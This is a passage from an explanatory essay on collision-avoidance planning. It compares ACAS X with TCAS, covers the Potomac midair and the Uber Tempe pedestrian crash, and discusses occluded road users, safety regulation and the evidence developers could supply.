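| Total risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% |

For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen with no system, there would be about 36 with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. ACAS X's own advice would cause more than half of those 15. Disruptive alerts fell by 28%. The TCAS figure is much lower than in 2012, so the two sets of tests are evidently not comparable, but ACAS X did better than TCAS in both.

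Later studies by the US Federal Aviation Administration found a smaller safety gain, 20%, but 65% fewer alerts, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The studies may have used different encounters, or later tuning may have given up some of the extra safety to reduce alerts. Fewer alerts can also improve safety, since pilots may come to distrust a system that often interrupts normal flying. In some settings, over 80% of TCAS alerts come during normal procedures that pose no collision risk.

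All of these comparisons test the whole policy in simulation, so their results include any loss from using QMDP. They don't measure that loss separately, because none of them includes a planner that reasons more fully over beliefs.

A finite table can also be checked exhaustively. At a microsecond per state, a computer could examine the recommended advisory for all 10 million states in about 10 seconds. The check also has a clear aim, because the advice must not lead to a collision. Researchers often use aircraft collision avoidance as a test case for formal proofs, but few of their studies have dealt with systems that will fly on commercial aircraft.

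Checking every state would still miss part of the system's behaviour. In the altitude example, the best advice is to descend if the aircraft is certainly lower and to climb if it is certainly higher. At 60%, the system gives no advice, which the table would not choose for either state. Engineers therefore have to test the table together with the tracker that supplies the beliefs. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues studied ways to store such tables in less space. A result proved for the original table holds for a compressed one only if compression preserves the choices that result depends on.

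### From standard to cockpit

The performance standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, was finished in 2018. According to FAA slides, the US equipment standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020. The agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs in March 2022. Boeing and Airbus would not fit a system they could not certify for European airspace, and the European Union (2025) did not accept ACAS Xa until February 2025. FlightGlobal reported that the rule took effect on 10 March and lets aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats, or a maximum take-off weight above 5.7 tonnes, carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS.

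In January 2026, the NTSB found that no operational ACAS Xa system was in use, although the International Federation of Airworthiness describes it as already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. The NTSB's account is more convincing for that date because its investigators checked which equipment airlines could obtain and found no ACAS Xa hardware for the type of airliner in the accident. Airlines have had no legal duty to switch, and manufacturers may keep producing existing TCAS models indefinitely.

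In that accident, on 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. TCAS warned the airliner's crew about nearby traffic roughly 20 seconds before the collision. It did not advise them to climb or descend, because it withholds such advice below 900 feet during a descent to avoid needless alerts near the ground.

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) reports that, in a simulation of the same flight, ACAS Xa gave its traffic warning 8 seconds earlier. But ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits as TCAS, so it would not have advised a manoeuvre either. When investigators lowered those limits to 300 feet in simulation, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. In this case, a fixed rule about when the system may act mattered far more than how it reasons over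 beliefs. The limits date from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger false alerts. Modern transponders can signal that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had adjusted the limits.

The US Congress has considered requiring aircraft that now need TCAS to move to ACAS Xa. One bill would set up a committee to recommend how and when they should switch, according to a summary from the House Armed Services Committee. In late July 2026 the NTSB was still urging the House and Senate to reconcile their competing bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

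### The test vehicle that kept forgetting a pedestrian's path

ACAS Xa, the collision avoidance system for airliners, gets most of its information from signals that other aircraft transmit. It offers no protection against an aircraft that has no working transponder and does not broadcast its position. A road vehicle has to detect and identify everything with its own sensors, and errors at that stage can spoil the plan by giving the planner wrong inputs.

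On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the system data reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the vehicle was travelling at about 20 metres per second when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. Nothing hid her from the sensors, and the system reported no faults during the trip.

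The software gave each object a class, such as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". It predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of that class. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
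| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the last row is the only one in which the system predicted that she would enter the vehicle's path.

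A tracker that keeps discarding its history may never have enough measurements to establish that a person is moving. Suppose a person walks at 1.4 metres per second and each position measurement has a standard error of 0.2 metres. Two measurements one second apart give the walking speed with a standard error of 0.28 metres per second, so the sideways movement is obvious. If the measurements are only a tenth of a second apart, the standard error is 2.8 metres per second, twice the walking speed.

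A Bayes update over position, speed and class together would avoid this problem. New evidence that an object is a bicycle changes the probability of each class, but it doesn't erase what earlier measurements showed about the object's motion. Even if the class remained uncertain, the tracker could predict that something was crossing the road. The failure was in how the system tracked the pedestrian, so a better search over future actions would have started from the same wrong prediction.

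Uber's system made matters worse by holding back braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber had added the delay to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the vehicle covered about 19 metres during the delay. By the end of the delay, the collision was unavoidable, and the design did not allow full braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The vehicle was still travelling at about 17 metres per second just before it hit the pedestrian.

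The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone, as the probable cause, rather than the tracker or the delay. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of operators among the contributing causes. It also criticised Uber for switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second can stop within that distance by braking at a steady 2.3 metres per second squared, less than a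 third of what hard braking can achieve. The simulation shows how much earlier the vehicle could have acted if it had tracked the pedestrian properly. It doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history, because Uber had also changed how the system combined its sensors. Uber also ran the test itself, on the case it had set out to fix.

### Collisions with road users hidden from view

In Tempe the sensors detected the pedestrian but the software misjudged her path. Robotaxis have also hit road users whom a larger vehicle had hidden. Nyberg and colleagues describe three such collisions from reports that Waymo, a robotaxi company, submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator:

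- In October 2023, a Waymo vehicle collided with a car at a junction in San Francisco. A city bus had hidden the car.
- In February 2024, another struck a cyclist behind a delivery truck, also at a San Francisco junction.
- In April 2024, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix collided with a car turning left across its path. An SUV that had stopped in the next lane had blocked the view.

The reports mention only minor injuries and do not assign blame. Nyberg and colleagues point out that the human drivers did not avoid the collisions either, so the situations were evidently hard for everyone.

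These accounts don't show whether a better planner would have helped. Waymo's software might have given a hidden road user too low a probability, or assumed they would be moving more slowly than they were. It might equally have represented the hazard well and accepted a small risk, as the best policy at the blind junction does. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and a description of the collision isn't enough to tell which is correct. Three collisions also aren't enough to calculate a rate, which would require knowing how often the vehicles passed blocked views without incident.

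Other companies' disclosures have similar limits. Apple's 2023 report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles listed 11 occasions when a safety driver took over because something blocked the sensors' view. Blocked views therefore caused trouble in ordinary testing, but an outsider can't tell from the count what the planner would have done if the driver hadn't taken over.

### What regulators ask for

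In aviation, an approximate planner has a clear target. The developers of ACAS X required it to match or beat TCAS in the same simulated encounters on every measure, including the internationally accepted risk ratio. Because they compared it with TCAS, nobody had to show that QMDP was close to the best possible policy.

Road vehicles had no equivalent test when the NTSB reported on Tempe in November 2019. NHTSA had published three policies on automated vehicles since 2016, but it had set no mandatory standard for automated driving and had no method for evaluating it. Its 2017 policy listed 12 safety topics, including validation methods and how a vehicle falls back to a safe state, and invited developers to write their own safety assessments. Submitting one was voluntary, and NHTSA did not approve or reject the assessments. Arizona asked companies that tested cars with nobody inside to state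 in writing that the cars could reach a safe condition after a failure, but it had no process for verifying the statement.

Industry standards set safety requirements without prescribing how a vehicle should plan. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation, as with the tracker in Tempe. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. An approximate planner can satisfy such standards, but the developer has to justify what the approximation leaves out.

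United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets a requirement on outcomes by prohibiting an active system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A cyclist behind a delivery truck is foreseeable, but whether a collision is preventable depends partly on decisions the vehicle makes before anyone appears. If the cyclist comes into view 8 metres ahead and the vehicle can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from speeds up to 10.5 metres per second with a delay of 0.1 seconds before braking, but only up to 8 metres per second with a delay of 0.5 seconds.

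### Evidence that a developer could supply

Logged beliefs would make collisions much easier to explain. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail because the vehicle had recorded its classifications and predicted paths. A log for a belief-space planner should also include the possibilities the system considered less likely, since a hidden cyclist may be among them. This takes little storage. A thousand particles of six four-byte numbers each, saved ten times a second, take about 0.9 gigabytes an hour.

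Developers could use the same logs to test calibration by checking whether events with a stated probability happen that often. A blocked area usually comes into view a few seconds later, so the vehicle can often detect whether anyone was there. If a planner gives a 5% probability of a hidden road user on 1,000 occasions, there should be about 50, with a standard error of 7. Finding 80 would show that the planner badly underestimates the danger. Rarer hazards need more data, since a stated probability of 0.1% would produce only about 100 cases in 100,000 occasions. Developers also need an independent record of who was there, because they would otherwise miss road users whom the sensors never detect, such as an unlit cyclist.

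Missed deadlines are much easier to measure. A planner that runs ten times a second makes 30,000 plans in 50 minutes. If none is late, and whether one plan is late doesn't affect the others, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 plans miss the deadline. But late plans tend to cluster on crowded streets, so 50 minutes on an empty road would prove little. The developer should report the rate of late plans separately for busy scenes and blocked views, along with what the vehicle does when a plan is late.

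Tests with hidden hazards can show whether all this leads to safer driving. A tester can place a dummy cyclist behind a parked truck in some runs and leave the space empty in others, with the same view from the vehicle's starting point. The vehicle should behave the same way in both cases until the cyclist could come into view. Its speed as it reaches the end of the truck shows how much it allows for someone it cannot see, and the runs with a cyclist show whether that allowance is enough. Varying the truck's position, the cyclist's speed and the light would make it harder for a developer to tune the planner to one scene, as Uber may have done when it replayed its own crash in simulation.
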